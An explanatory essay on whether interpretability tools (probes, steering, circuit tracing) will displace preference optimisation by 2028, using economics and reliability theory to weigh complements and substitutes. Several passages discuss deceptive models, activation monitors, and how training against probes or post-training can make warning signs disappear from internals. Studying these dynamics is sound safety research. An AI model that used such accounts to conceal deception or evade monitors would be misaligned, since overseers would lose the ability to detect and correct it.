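# The complementarity objection to forecasting a shift from preference optimisation to interpretability

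## The two families of methods and the question about 2028

A large language model is a neural network that continues text by assigning a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Developers first train it to predict enormous amounts of text, mostly from the web, but this does not yet make it an assistant. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B, a strong model at this stage. Given the opening words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", it supplied George W. Bush and then continued with text about the governor of Florida, a gambling law and the Gregorian calendar. A model with further training answered in two sentences and stopped. Developers call this further training post-training, and much of the work of alignment (getting a model to behave as its makers intend) happens at this stage.

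Preference optimisation is post-training that adjusts a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it computes, so that it favours outputs that rank or score higher according to people, other models or written principles. Internals-based tools directly read or change the weights or the activations, which are the intermediate numbers a model computes at each layer for each token. Forecasters have asked whether internals-based tools will have taken over from preference optimisation by 2028. The complementarity objection is that this question is ill-posed.

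### Preference optimisation, step by step

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the best-known form of preference optimisation, and most descriptions of it follow OpenAI's InstructGPT project. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired 40 contractors, who first wrote good answers for GPT-3 to learn to reproduce, on about 13,000 prompts. The contractors then ranked several of the model's outputs from best to worst for each of about 33,000 prompts.

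A training algorithm cannot maximise a pile of rankings, so the researchers trained a second network, the reward model, to turn a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ into a single number $r(x,y)$. The usual link between those numbers and human choices is the Bradley–Terry model, under which the probability that a person prefers answer $y_1$ to answer $y_2$ depends only on the gap between their rewards:

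$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Fitting the reward model means finding the $r$ that maximises the probability of the choices people made.

In the last step the language model writes answers to a further set of prompts (31,000 of them for InstructGPT, with no human labels), the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm called PPO shifts the weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write the goal of this step as

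$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

The model in training is $\pi_\theta$, with weights $\theta$, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy from before the step began. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over prompts and the model's own answers. The KL term measures how much the two models' probabilities differ, and $\beta$ sets how strongly that difference is penalised. The penalty matters because the reward model is accurate only on text that resembles what people compared. Without it, training could settle on odd answers that score well but that nobody likes.

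The effect was large enough that labellers preferred the outputs of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion. But Ouyang and colleagues cautioned that they had aligned the model to the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their own labellers and researchers, and not to any broader notion of human values.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) pursues the same goal with no separate reward model and no reinforcement learning. The derivation is short. The objective above has an exact solution, in which the best model is the reference model with each answer's probability multiplied by $\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$ and then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. Turned around, that relation expresses the reward through the model itself, as $\beta \log\big(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$ plus a term that depends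 on the prompt alone. Estimating the extra term would be expensive, but Bradley–Terry uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the term cancels. What remains is a loss that a developer can minimise directly on the comparisons:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta \log \rho(y_w) - \beta \log \rho(y_l)\big)\Big]$$

Here $y_w$ is the answer the labeller preferred and $y_l$ the one the labeller rejected. The ratio $\rho(y) = \pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$ compares an answer's probability under the model in training with its probability under the frozen copy. The average now runs over the collected comparisons, and the other symbols keep their meanings. At the start the two models are identical, so both ratios equal one and the loss on every pair is $\log 2$, about 0.69. If training then doubles the probability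 of the preferred answer in a pair and halves that of the rejected one, the loss on that pair falls to about 0.63, using an illustrative $\beta$ of 0.1. Each update gives the most weight to pairs that the model still orders wrongly. According to Lambert, DPO appeared in May 2023 but had little visible effect until late that year, when several groups got it to work by taking smaller training steps.

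Human comparisons are now one of several sources of the training signal. In Constitutional AI, a model judges answers against written principles, and its judgements replace human ones. Anthropic has trained its Claude models with versions of this technique since 2023. It published a new constitution in January 2026, and Claude uses it to write training conversations and rank responses. Rubrics are narrower. A rubric is often a checklist for a single prompt, and a grading model scores each item. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) gives the reward as a weighted sum of the item scores and describes how rubric-based feedback can be used for either reinforcement learning or DPO.

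Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) fits the label "preference optimisation" less well, because its rewards don't depend on anyone's preferences. It applies mostly to mathematics and coding. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) explains that a deterministic check can establish whether an answer in these fields is right, for example by comparing it with a known solution. Lambert treats RLVR as a separate kind of training and describes RLHF as "now just one piece of post-training".

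### Tools that read or change the internals

Neel Nanda runs a team at Google DeepMind that studies the inner workings of models. He said in an interview with 80,000 Hours that anyone who has a model can see all of its activations, but these are lists of numbers and nobody knows what the numbers mean.

A linear probe is the simplest attempt to find out. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, define it as a weighted sum of activations, averaged over the tokens of a text:

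$$f(S) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} w^{\top} x_j$$

The text $S$ has $n$ tokens, $x_j$ is the list of activations at token $j$, and $w$ is a list of weights of the same length. Developers learn $w$ from labelled texts, such as harmful and harmless requests, and pick a threshold above which the probe raises an alarm. Astral Codex Ten gives a toy example with three neurons, whose activations average (0.8, 0, 0.35) when the model processes text about cats. If those three numbers are used as the weights, a typical cat text scores about 0.76 and a text that produces (0, 0.9, 0) scores zero. Since the model computes its activations anyway, running the probe takes very little extra computation.

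Steering takes a direction of this kind and adds it to the activations. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, use the form

$$h \;\rightarrow\; h + \alpha\,\|h\|\,\frac{\Delta}{\|\Delta\|}$$

where $h$ is the activation, $\Delta$ the direction, $\alpha$ the strength of the push, and the double bars denote length. Their example is a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". Claude Opus 4.6 would finish the second line with "rabbit". The researchers added a direction at the line break that stood for a mouse in place of a rabbit, and at sufficient strength "mouse" and "house" became the commonest endings. This worked only about half the time, and some of the altered verses came out garbled. The weights stayed exactly as they were, so without the added direction the model would go back to its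 rabbit.

With a probe, a researcher has to decide beforehand which concept to look for. Sparse autoencoders remove that requirement. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites an activation $x$ as a sum of a few directions $d_i$ from a large learned dictionary, each with its own strength $a_i$. A common way to train one is to minimise

$$\Big\|x - \sum_i a_i d_i\Big\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i |a_i|$$

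The first part penalises poor reconstruction. The second, with a weight $\lambda$, pushes most of the strengths to zero, so that only a few directions, called features, describe each activation. Anthropic found a feature in its Claude 3 Sonnet model that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge in English, Japanese, Chinese and Greek. Later work reduced enthusiasm for the method. According to Astral Codex Ten, separate teams that mapped the same model reported different results, and a feature that researchers had interpreted as "God" might respond to any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring passage.

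Circuit tracing follows how features act on one another. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, replace some of a model's processing blocks with a more readable stand-in made of sparse features, and then draw a graph of the computation behind one particular output. The arrow from feature $s$ to feature $t$ carries the weight

$$A_{s\rightarrow t} = a_s\, w_{s\rightarrow t}$$

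which is the activity of the source times the strength of the connection. Given the made-up name "The National Digital Analytics Group" and an opening bracket with the letter N, their model completed the acronym with DAG. The graph has three main paths, one each from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group", which run through features for the initial of each word and meet at a feature for saying "DAG". These graphs are partial. Running on its own, the best stand-in for the small model in the study matched the original's next token on half of the test prompts. The method also leaves out why the model attends to one earlier word and not another. The researchers therefore check a graph by perturbing a feature and seeing whether the rest of the model responds as the arrows predict.

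Natural language autoencoders, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced in May 2026, describe a model's activations in prose. One copy of the model, the verbaliser, receives an activation $h$ and writes a description $z$. A second copy, the reconstructor, receives only $z$ and has to recover $h$. Training minimises the average of $\|h - \mathrm{AR}(z)\|^2$, where $\mathrm{AR}(z)$ is the reconstructor's attempt, which penalises descriptions that drop information. The trained autoencoders recover 60 to 80% of the variance in the activations. The objective does not require descriptions to be true, and some contain false details. For a text about a historical dynasty, for example, the verbaliser may name a king whom the text never mentions. Anthropic nonetheless used the method in its audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before release. The verbaliser is trained by reinforcement learning, with the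 quality of the reconstruction as its reward, so the training algorithm does not distinguish the two families.

### The wording of the question

The forecasting question runs as follows:

> Will production alignment in 2028 remain dominated by preference optimisation, or will it have shifted to probes, steering and circuit-level intervention?

"Production alignment" means the methods that developers apply to models they release to users. "Dominated" has no defined measure, and the scope of the first option is also unclear. If it covers only training on human comparisons, Lambert's account suggests that its dominance is already fading. If it includes every kind of reinforcement learning after pretraining, it is hard to imagine what could displace it in two years.

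The second option has a worse problem because it groups tools that detect with tools that intervene, even though they differ in what they alter. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (Naseem, 2026) separates them, placing probes under observational analysis, steering under causal intervention, and circuit discovery in its own category.

| Method | What it works from | What it changes |
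|---|---|---|
| Preference optimisation | Ranked or scored outputs | The weights, permanently |
| Linear probe | Activations | Nothing |
| Sparse autoencoder | Activations | Nothing, unless someone steers with a feature |
| Circuit tracing | Activations and connections on one prompt | Nothing, unless someone then alters a feature |
| Natural language autoencoder | Activations | Nothing, unless someone steers with an edited description |
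| Steering | A chosen direction | The activations, while the model runs |

A probe that flags a dangerous request doesn't make the model less likely to answer it, so another system has to block the reply or a person has to review it. Steering changes the model's behaviour without retraining, which makes it a much more plausible rival to preference optimisation than probing. "Circuit-level intervention" is harder to classify because finding a circuit and altering one are separate acts that often use the same software. For example, the open-source library *circuit-tracer* draws the graph and also lets a user set features to arbitrary values to see how the output changes.

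By 2028, every large developer might run probes on all its traffic and still train on preferences, while none steers a released model. In that case, a forecaster who had chosen the second option with probes in mind would claim to have been right, but one who had steering in mind would have to concede. A forecaster who had chosen the first option would see no reason to concede.

According to the complementarity objection, preference training shapes what a model does, while interpretability tools are used to examine its internals and detect where that training has failed, so neither can replace the other. On this view, the question about 2028 has no right answer because it is framed as a competition between two methods that do different jobs in the same system.

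## The argument that asking which method wins is a mistake

Written out in steps, the complementarity objection runs:

1. Preference training changes what a model tends to do.
2. Internals-based tools report on a model after training has shaped it, and they do nothing else.
3. A safe deployment needs both jobs: shaping behaviour, and catching the failures that remain.
4. Methods that do different jobs do not compete.
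5. The question of which method will dominate presupposes that the two compete for one job.
6. So the question has no good answer.

If all of this is right, forecasters might as well ask whether hospitals in 2028 will rely on drugs or on scanners.

### Who holds which part

The argument combines claims from several writers, none of whom was discussing the 2028 forecast. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, describes the division of labour most clearly in *The Urgency of Interpretability*. He gives the example of a doctor who scans a patient, prescribes a drug and scans again to see how the treatment is going. In a footnote, he writes that interpretability should be the test set for alignment, and RLHF, constitutional AI and similar methods the training set. A test set is data that developers hold back so that they can check a model on examples it has never trained on. Developers should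 therefore be very hesitant to train production models on the output of interpretability tools, because that output would then no longer be independent of the training. They should also avoid consulting the tools too often while they adjust a single production run, because each consultation leaks a little information about the test into the training.

Sengupta, Seth and Sankarapu (2025), in *Interpretability as Alignment*, divide the work in much the same way. Behavioural methods shape outputs at scale, and interpretability is then used to look for reward hacking, deception or brittle circuits that pass surface tests. In their list, RLHF covers unwanted behaviour, red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) covers exploits, and mechanistic interpretability covers inner failures. They propose auditing a model's circuits in addition to using RLHF, and conclude that alignment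 needs "a joint approach". Their position paper has no experiments of its own, and they waver on how practical interpretability is. They rate mechanistic interpretability as more scalable than RLHF in their comparison table, but concede in the text that some of its main tools don't yet scale to frontier models. Naseem comes closest to the wording of the objection, advising that interpretability "should complement rather than replace other alignment research".

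The case for needing several methods at once comes mainly from Nanda's May 2025 post, *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI*, which was partly a response to Amodei's essay. Nanda argued against a view he had once held, that interpretability is the realistic way to get very reliable safeguards because a deceptive model can write whatever its overseers want to read but would struggle to fake its internal computation. He answered that evidence from the internals has deep problems too. Sparse autoencoders miss things, and researchers have no ground truth to check their explanations against. A failure to find deception proves little, since nobody knows whether understanding 90% of a model would be enough, or 99.99%.

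Nanda doubted that any current approach would be highly reliable against superintelligent systems, and suggested that "highly reliable" meant roughly a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe. He therefore recommended using several methods in layers. A probe takes so little compute that it can run all the time, and when it fires it can trigger a check that takes more, such as a second language model that reads the first one's chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it answers). A layer is worth having as long as it detects some problems and its mistakes differ from those of the other layers. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda for 80,000 Hours that July, summarised the hope as detecting 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time, with other techniques to fill the gaps.

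Nanda's portfolio consists mostly of detectors, though. He was comparing probes and circuit analysis with text monitors (models or classifiers that judge what a model reads and writes) and behavioural tests, not with preference training. This supports the claim that a developer needs more than one kind of check, but the objection needs a slightly different claim. Text monitors can also do the catching, and Nanda thought that chain-of-thought monitoring looked like an easier source of progress than interpretability. If text monitors caught enough on their own, a safe deployment would still need both shaping and catching, but it wouldn't need internals-based tools. The objection shows at most that training can't displace detection. It doesn't show that text monitors can't displace probes, and since the two do the same job, text monitors may be the real rivals to probes.

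OpenAI organises its work along these lines. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) lists three safeguards: monitoring detects worrying behaviour, alignment makes it less likely, and security measures limit what a model can reach. The monitoring starts with classifiers that read activations at every token the model produces. These pass suspicious cases to automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and whatever reasoning is available.

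### What the objection proves against the question

A question about the future can fail in several ways. It can rest on a false presupposition, such as whether Norway's next president will be a woman. Norway has a king and no president, so neither yes nor no is right. It can depend on a term that has no measure, such as "greater" in the question of whether London or Paris will be the greater city in 2028. Or its answer can be easy to look up but uninformative, such as whether hospitals will still use drugs.

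The objection is that the forecasting question falsely presupposes that the two methods compete, and this is partly right. The word "dominated" doesn't by itself imply that they do the same job. Wages dominate the costs of many restaurants, although cooks and ovens do different work. But "or will it have shifted to" implies that internals-based tools can gain only if preference optimisation declines. The question's two options therefore leave out a 2028 in which developers use both heavily. A forecaster can fix this by adding a third option, "both in wide use". The argument doesn't show that it is meaningless to ask about the relative weight of the two methods.

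The lack of a measure is a separate fault, which the question would have even if every premise of the objection were false. But the objection helps explain why a measure is hard to find. Coal and gas plants both make electricity, so a question about which will dominate has an obvious default measure, the share of electricity each supplies. Two methods with different jobs have no common product, so whoever writes the question has to choose a measure and defend it.

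The usefulness of a forecast depends on how "dominated" is defined. If it means only that every large developer still trains on preferences, the answer for 2028 is almost certainly yes, and a forecast adds nothing. That answer could stay the same even if interpretability fully met Amodei's goal of reliably detecting most model problems by 2027.

### Three readings of "dominate"

A defender of the original question can use the restaurant example to argue that people often compare the importance of unlike things. A forecaster who writes "dominate" may mean a share of spending, a share of the reduction in risk, or influence over what developers release.

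Spending on the methods can be compared in a common unit whether or not they compete for one job, and an auditor with access to the accounts could determine which receives more. The published figures are much too coarse for that. OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses compute equal to roughly 20% of the inference compute it monitors (inference is running a model, as opposed to training it). That figure doesn't separate the classifiers that read activations from the investigators that read text, and it excludes preference training.

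Even complete accounts of spending might mislead, because probes are so cheap that a developer could depend heavily on them and spend almost nothing. A question about spending is answerable in principle, and the answer would help someone decide where to work or what to fund, but it's a poor guide to which method keeps a deployment safe.

Most people who ask which method wins probably care about risk, so they would need to compare the methods by how much harm each prevents. Nobody can observe that directly, because it depends on what the same model would have done without the training or without the monitor. Even perfect knowledge might not settle how much credit each method gets, since that can depend on which one counts first.

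OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published in September with its GPT-6 Astra model, nevertheless ranks alignment above monitoring. It calls alignment "the primary lever" for preventing misaligned behaviour and describes monitoring as an additional layer of protection. A developer can evidently find a ranking meaningful even when the methods do different jobs, which counts against the view that such comparisons are nonsense. But OpenAI gave no number, and it was ranking prevention above detection in general. Neither side of its ranking matches a family in the forecast, because its alignment work runs from the composition of the pretraining data to the grading of answers in reinforcement learning, and its monitors use text as well as activations. To settle a question about shares of risk reduction, forecasters would need a panel of judges who had first agreed on how to divide the credit between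 methods.

Influence over release decisions looks more promising, because outsiders can sometimes see a delay or a withdrawal. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a similar decision inside the company. During limited internal use of a model for long-running tasks, OpenAI observed failures that its pre-deployment evaluations had not captured, so it paused access. It then built new evaluations, improved the model's alignment and added monitoring of whole sequences of actions before restoring limited access.

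The contributions of preference training and interpretability are hard to compare as amounts of influence. Preference training produces the candidate model, while the decision to release it rests on evidence about how it behaves. Evidence from a model's internals should therefore be compared with evidence from its behaviour and its text. The comparison does lead to a good question, but only if this behavioural evidence takes the place of preference training. The question is then whether, in 2028, findings from inside a model will decide any releases or developers will still go by behaviour.

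Nanda's remarks from early 2026 point towards behaviour rather than interpretability. In February he wrote in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* that Anthropic had only very recently started to mention interpretability in its system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. He considered those uses experimental and "non-load-bearing". Forecasters would learn something from whether that has changed by 2028.

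### The two premises that evidence can test

The objection depends on two claims that could turn out to be false: that internals-based tools only detect, and that methods used for different purposes don't compete.

The first claim is already false if it is about what is possible. Steering is the obvious counterexample. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) also uses probes as a training signal, and *The Anatomy of Alignment* (Ferrao, van der Lende and colleagues, 2025) carries out preference optimisation by steering sparse features, so its method belongs to both families. Sengupta and colleagues want interpretability to guide how developers build models from the start, with modular and sparse designs, and they accept that these constraints trade off against raw capacity.

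Training methods can also resemble interpretability tools or help detect deception. A commenter on Nanda's February post points out that a reward model with a linear output layer is basically a probe on the last layer of a network, which would mean that RLHF has always used one. The comparison isn't exact, because the output layer usually takes the reward model's own activations as input, not those of the model being trained. Nanda also lists fine-tuning a model to be more truthful or forthcoming among the ways to expose deception without looking inside it.

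The premise that the two families of methods do different jobs survives only as a rule about how developers should behave. Amodei wrote about what interpretability *should* be, and his warning against training on its outputs would be pointless if nobody could do it. If developers follow the rule until 2028, internals-based tools will mostly not be used to shape models, and the objection will be roughly right. If they abandon it, the two families will compete for the same job, and it will largely make sense again to forecast which one wins.

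Some people would welcome that competition. *Interpretability is the best path to alignment*, a LessWrong post, presents interpretability as a more robust alternative to RLHF. Developers would find the circuits behind bad behaviour and edit them. The post gives no example of a released model repaired this way. One commenter replied that steering has similar effects to prompting and may share its weakness, so steering a model towards being nice could produce one that only looks nice to people.

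People disagree about whether the rule should last. In the February post, Nanda argues that all training puts pressure on some proxy for good behaviour, and he sees no fundamental reason to allow training on outputs but forbid it on internals. He also thinks it is unsettled whether interpretability is even useful as a test set. A critic in the comments defended keeping a detector out of training so that it remains an independent check. A developer that trains only on behaviour can still check the chain of thought and then the internals. If it trains against the internals and the warning signs disappear, it may only have taught the model to hide them.

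Nanda replied that internals are a large category, and that other tools may still work if linear probes break. Experiments could settle much of this disagreement. The commenters also disagreed about how soon developers might adopt the practice. Nanda said he would be very surprised to see it in frontier developers' training systems soon, because he expected it to be so awkward to add. Another participant estimated that the necessary changes would take a few days.

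The claim that methods with different jobs don't compete is weaker still. A lock and a night guard do different jobs, but a shopkeeper with a fixed budget has to choose between a better lock and more hours of guarding, and a good enough lock may make the guard unnecessary. Developers face the same kind of choice. The computing power OpenAI uses for monitoring is not available for training, and researchers' time is limited too. In the LessWrong discussion of *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI*, a commenter who works on controlling untrusted models named two goals that interpretability doesn't obviously help much with: convincing other people that a model is deceptive, and safely deploying a model already known to scheme. The commenter concluded that this makes interpretability "a worse target for research effort".

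One method can also make the other less useful, even though they do different jobs. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work in which post-training with methods such as RLVR shifted a model's internal states so that probes detected less, even while its behaviour appeared to improve. Knowing that the methods do different jobs doesn't tell us whether this is typical or whether better training usually makes probes more useful. That depends on how much each method adds when the other is already in use.

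## What "complement" and "substitute" mean for layers of safety

Suppose that 10% of the risky requests a model receives would end in harm if its developer did nothing. Preference training cuts this to 1%. A monitor that reads the model's activations then blocks 90% of the remaining failures, so with both layers, 0.1% of risky requests still end in harm. Whether the two layers in this hypothetical example are complements depends on what "complement" means.

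| Layers in use | Risky requests that end in harm | Harm prevented |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 10% | 0 |
| Training only | 1% | 9 points |
| Monitor only | 1% | 9 points |
| Both | 0.1% | 9.9 points |

Training and monitoring are complements in the functional sense because they do different jobs in one system. Training shapes the model, and the monitor catches what gets through. Economists, however, call two inputs substitutes when more of one lowers the value of adding the other. By that test these layers are substitutes, since the monitor prevents 9 percentage points of harm if the model is untrained and only 0.9 if it is trained.

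### The value of adding a second layer

In the lecture slides *Supermodularity*, Yildiz distinguishes two ways activities can be complementary. One activity may make another possible (or at least not prevent it), or it may make the other more profitable. Training and monitoring don't prevent each other, so they are complementary in a weak version of the first sense, but in the example neither makes the other more profitable.

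The exact form of that test comes from the economists Francis Edgeworth and Vilfredo Pareto. Hicks and Allen (1934), in *A Reconsideration of the Theory of Value*, state it for a consumer who gets a benefit $u(x,y)$ from amounts $x$ and $y$ of two goods. The goods are complementary if

$$\frac{\partial^2 u}{\partial x\,\partial y} > 0$$

and competitive if the expression is negative. It is called a cross-partial derivative, and it measures how the benefit of slightly more $x$ changes as $y$ grows.

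For the two layers, let $t$ be the share of failures that training removes and $m$ the share that the monitor catches. If the monitor catches the same share of failures with or without training, the harm prevented, in percentage points, is

$$B(t,m) = 10\,(t + m - tm)$$

Setting both shares to 0.9 gives 9.9. The cross-partial derivative is −10 for all values of $t$ and $m$, so improving either layer never makes them complements.

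Reliability engineers know this formula well. They call two components parallel if the system works whenever at least one of them does. If the components work with probabilities $x_1$ and $x_2$, the system's reliability is $x_1 + x_2 - x_1x_2$ (Marichal, 2014, *Computing subsignatures of systems with exchangeable component lifetimes*). Training and monitoring are parallel because a risky request ends well if either layer deals with it.

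Components in series, by contrast, work as a system only if all of them work, and their reliabilities multiply. *Operation comfort vs. the importance of system components* (2021) measures a component's importance by the derivative of the system's reliability with respect to the component's reliability. For two components in series, this derivative is the reliability of the other component, so improving one makes the other more important. A probe and the mechanism that blocks flagged replies are in series. If the probe flags 90% of failures and the mechanism blocks 90% of those, the pair stops 81%, and either part alone stops nothing. The parts of a monitor can therefore be complements even though the whole monitor is a substitute for training.

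Developers often have to decide whether to use a layer at all, and derivatives don't apply directly to such a choice. Milgrom and Roberts (1994), in *Complementarities and Systems*, faced the same difficulty when they tried to explain why companies outside Japan often failed when they copied single features of Japanese firms. They built on a method from their 1990 paper *The Economics of Modern Manufacturing* that doesn't require smooth functions. Applied to two layers, their condition for complements is

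$$f(\text{training}) - f(\text{neither}) \;\le\; f(\text{both}) - f(\text{monitor})$$

where $f$ is the benefit. Training must add at least as much when the monitor is present as when it is absent. In the example it adds 9 points without the monitor and 0.9 with it, so the condition fails.

Reliability theory has an equivalent measure, joint reliability importance, which subtracts the left side of that inequality from the right. Here it is −8.1 points, whichever layer the developer adds first. *Marginal and joint reliability importance based on survival signature* (Eryilmaz, Coolen and Coolen-Maturi, 2017) reports that Hagstrom used the sign of this measure to define "reliability substitutes" and "reliability complements".

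### The scale changes the answer

Hicks and Allen set out Edgeworth and Pareto's definition in order to reject it. They argued that a utility function only ranks combinations of goods, so any increasing function $F$ of it would do equally well. But the cross-partial derivative of $F(u)$ is

$$F'(u)\,\frac{\partial^2 u}{\partial x\,\partial y} + F''(u)\,\frac{\partial u}{\partial x}\,\frac{\partial u}{\partial y}$$

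and the second term can reverse the sign. The same two goods could then be complements or substitutes depending on an arbitrary choice of $F$.

Harmful outcomes are a less arbitrary measure than utility because people can count them. But a developer might reasonably care about the number of failures, the factor by which they fall, or whether they stay under a limit, and the answer in the example is different for each.

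| What counts as the benefit | What the monitor adds without training | What it adds with training | The layers are |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm prevented | 9 points | 0.9 points | Substitutes |
| Factor by which failures fall | 10 | 10 | Independent |
| Staying under a limit of 0.2% | Nothing | Compliance | Complements |
| Staying under a limit of 2% | Compliance | Nothing | Substitutes |

Milgrom and Roberts give a rule that explains the pattern. If the benefit depends only on the sum of two efforts, the efforts are complements when each further unit adds more than the last. Here, each layer cuts harm by a factor of ten. The first cut prevents 9 percentage points of harm and the second only 0.9, so returns diminish and the layers are substitutes. If the only benefit comes from getting harm below a limit of 0.2%, the layers are complements, because the first cut doesn't reach the limit and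 the second does.

Whether a safe deployment needs both shaping and catching, as the objection assumes, depends on how well each layer works and how strict the limit on failures is. In the example, either layer alone leaves a failure rate of 1%, so a limit of 0.2% requires both. But if training cut failures a hundredfold, it would leave 0.1% by itself, and the developer could meet the limit without a monitor, even though the two layers' jobs would be the same as before.

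A limit can also mislead a developer who evaluates each layer separately. Milgrom and Roberts point out that several changes can each be worthless alone but valuable together. A developer who tested training without the monitor, and then the monitor without training, would find that each failed the 0.2% limit and might drop both.

A developer may still have good reason to buy both layers when they are substitutes. Over a million risky requests, the monitor's extra 0.9 points mean 9,000 fewer harmful outcomes. That may easily justify its cost, even though a monitor on an untrained model would prevent 90,000.

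### Dividing the credit

A forecaster who takes "dominate" to mean a share of the risk prevented has to divide 9.9 points between training and the monitor. Whichever layer the forecaster counts first gets 9 points, and the other gets 0.9. Developers train a model before they monitor it, but that order doesn't settle how much each layer contributes.

The usual way to avoid choosing an order is the Shapley value, named after the economist Lloyd Shapley, which averages a contributor's addition over every possible order. Each layer then receives

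$$\tfrac{1}{2}(9 + 0.9) = 4.95 \text{ points}$$

*Subsignatures of systems* (2012) contains a formula from reliability theory that uses the same weights for single components. It averages a component's importance as all the components' reliability rises together from zero to one. When two components are in parallel, each has an average importance of one half.

The Shapley value splits a total fairly, but it is a poor guide to which layers a developer could do without. Suppose again that training cuts failures a hundredfold. The two layers now prevent 9.99 points, and the Shapley value credits 5.445 of these to training and 4.545 to the monitor. The monitor still gets about 45% of the credit, although the developer could switch it off and stay under the 0.2% limit. Even if forecasters agreed to divide the credit this way, the shares could be of little use to someone deciding whether to keep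 a monitor.

### When both layers miss the same cases

So far the monitor has caught 90% of failures whether or not the model was trained. Eryilmaz and colleagues remark that reliability researchers may often assume independence for mathematical convenience. As an example of dependence, they give different types of electricity generators that tend to fail together because they are exposed to the same environmental stress. *Joint reliability-importance of components* (Armstrong, 1995) extended joint reliability importance to components whose failures are statistically dependent.

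Safety layers may share weaknesses too. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 risky requests would end in harm without safeguards. The monitor alone would catch 900 of these, and training alone would leave 100. If training removes easy and hard cases at the same rate, the monitor catches 90 of the remaining 100, leaving 10 harmful outcomes.

But training might mostly remove the crude failures that a monitor would also find easily. If the monitor catches only half of the failures that survive training, 50 harmful outcomes are left, or 0.5% of risky requests. The developer then exceeds the 0.2% limit even though neither layer performs worse on its own. The same two layers could leave anywhere from 0 to 100 failures, depending on how much their blind spots overlap.

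To stay under the limit, the monitor must catch at least 80% of the failures that survive training. Its catch rate on an untrained model doesn't determine whether it will. A monitor that caught 60% of failures before training but 90% of those that survived it would be much more useful than one that caught 90% before and 50% after, because it would leave 10 harmful outcomes instead of 50.

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, draw the same lesson for research. They imagine ten safety techniques that each fail 10% of the time. All ten fail together once in ten billion cases if the failures are independent, but 10% of the time if the failures are perfectly correlated, in which case the nine extra techniques add nothing. They conclude that researchers should often prefer a technique with unusual weaknesses to one that fails less often but in the same situations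 as the others.

They then compare seven alignment techniques against seven conditions that might defeat them. RLHF is vulnerable to five:

- very large or sudden gains in capability;
- deception that emerges early in training;
- emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task such as writing insecure code produces bad behaviour in many areas;
- tasks for which judging an answer is about as hard as producing it;
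- dangerous generalisation from the alignment training.

Their table marks representation engineering, a family of methods that includes steering, as vulnerable to only two of the five, early deception and dangerous generalisation. (In one passage of their discussion, they mention only deception.)

This gives some support to combining the two families, but Dung and Mai reached their ratings by argument and call the analysis exploratory. They also exclude monitoring, so their comparison applies to steering and related kinds of training, not to probes that only detect. The overlap they did find is troubling because the possibility that a model is deceiving its overseers is one of the main reasons to check its internals.

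### Why a share of spending can mislead

In Milgrom and Roberts's version of the price-theory definition, two inputs are complements if a rise in the cost of one reduces the use of the other. Hicks and Allen separated two effects of a price change. When a good becomes cheaper, the buyer is in effect richer and may buy more of everything, and the buyer also switches towards the cheaper good. Hicks and Allen defined complements by the switching alone.

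On their definition, two goods that make up the whole budget are always substitutes. Two goods can be complements only if the buyer can get less of a third. If a developer divides its budget between training, monitoring and work on making models more capable, cheaper monitoring could lead it to buy more training as well, and less capability work. Weinstein, in *Direct Complementarity*, shows how easily such labels change. Two financial assets that are substitutes may become complements if a fund that mixes them with a third asset replaces that third asset, although the investor's real options haven't changed. Simmons (1984), in *A Complement to Pearce on Complements*, joked that there were almost as many measures of complementarity as economists working on demand.

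The useful quantity for a question about shares of spending is the elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$, which measures how strongly the mix of two inputs responds to a change in their relative price. Hicks introduced it in *The Theory of Wages* (1932), and Joan Robinson discovered it independently, according to *Capital theory and the origins of the elasticity of substitution (1932–35)* (García Molina, 2005). The elasticity is zero when production needs the inputs in fixed proportions and infinite when the inputs are interchangeable. Hicks derived the rule, in the chapter *Distribution and Economic Progress*, that an input's share of total income rises with its supply only if the elasticity is above 1.

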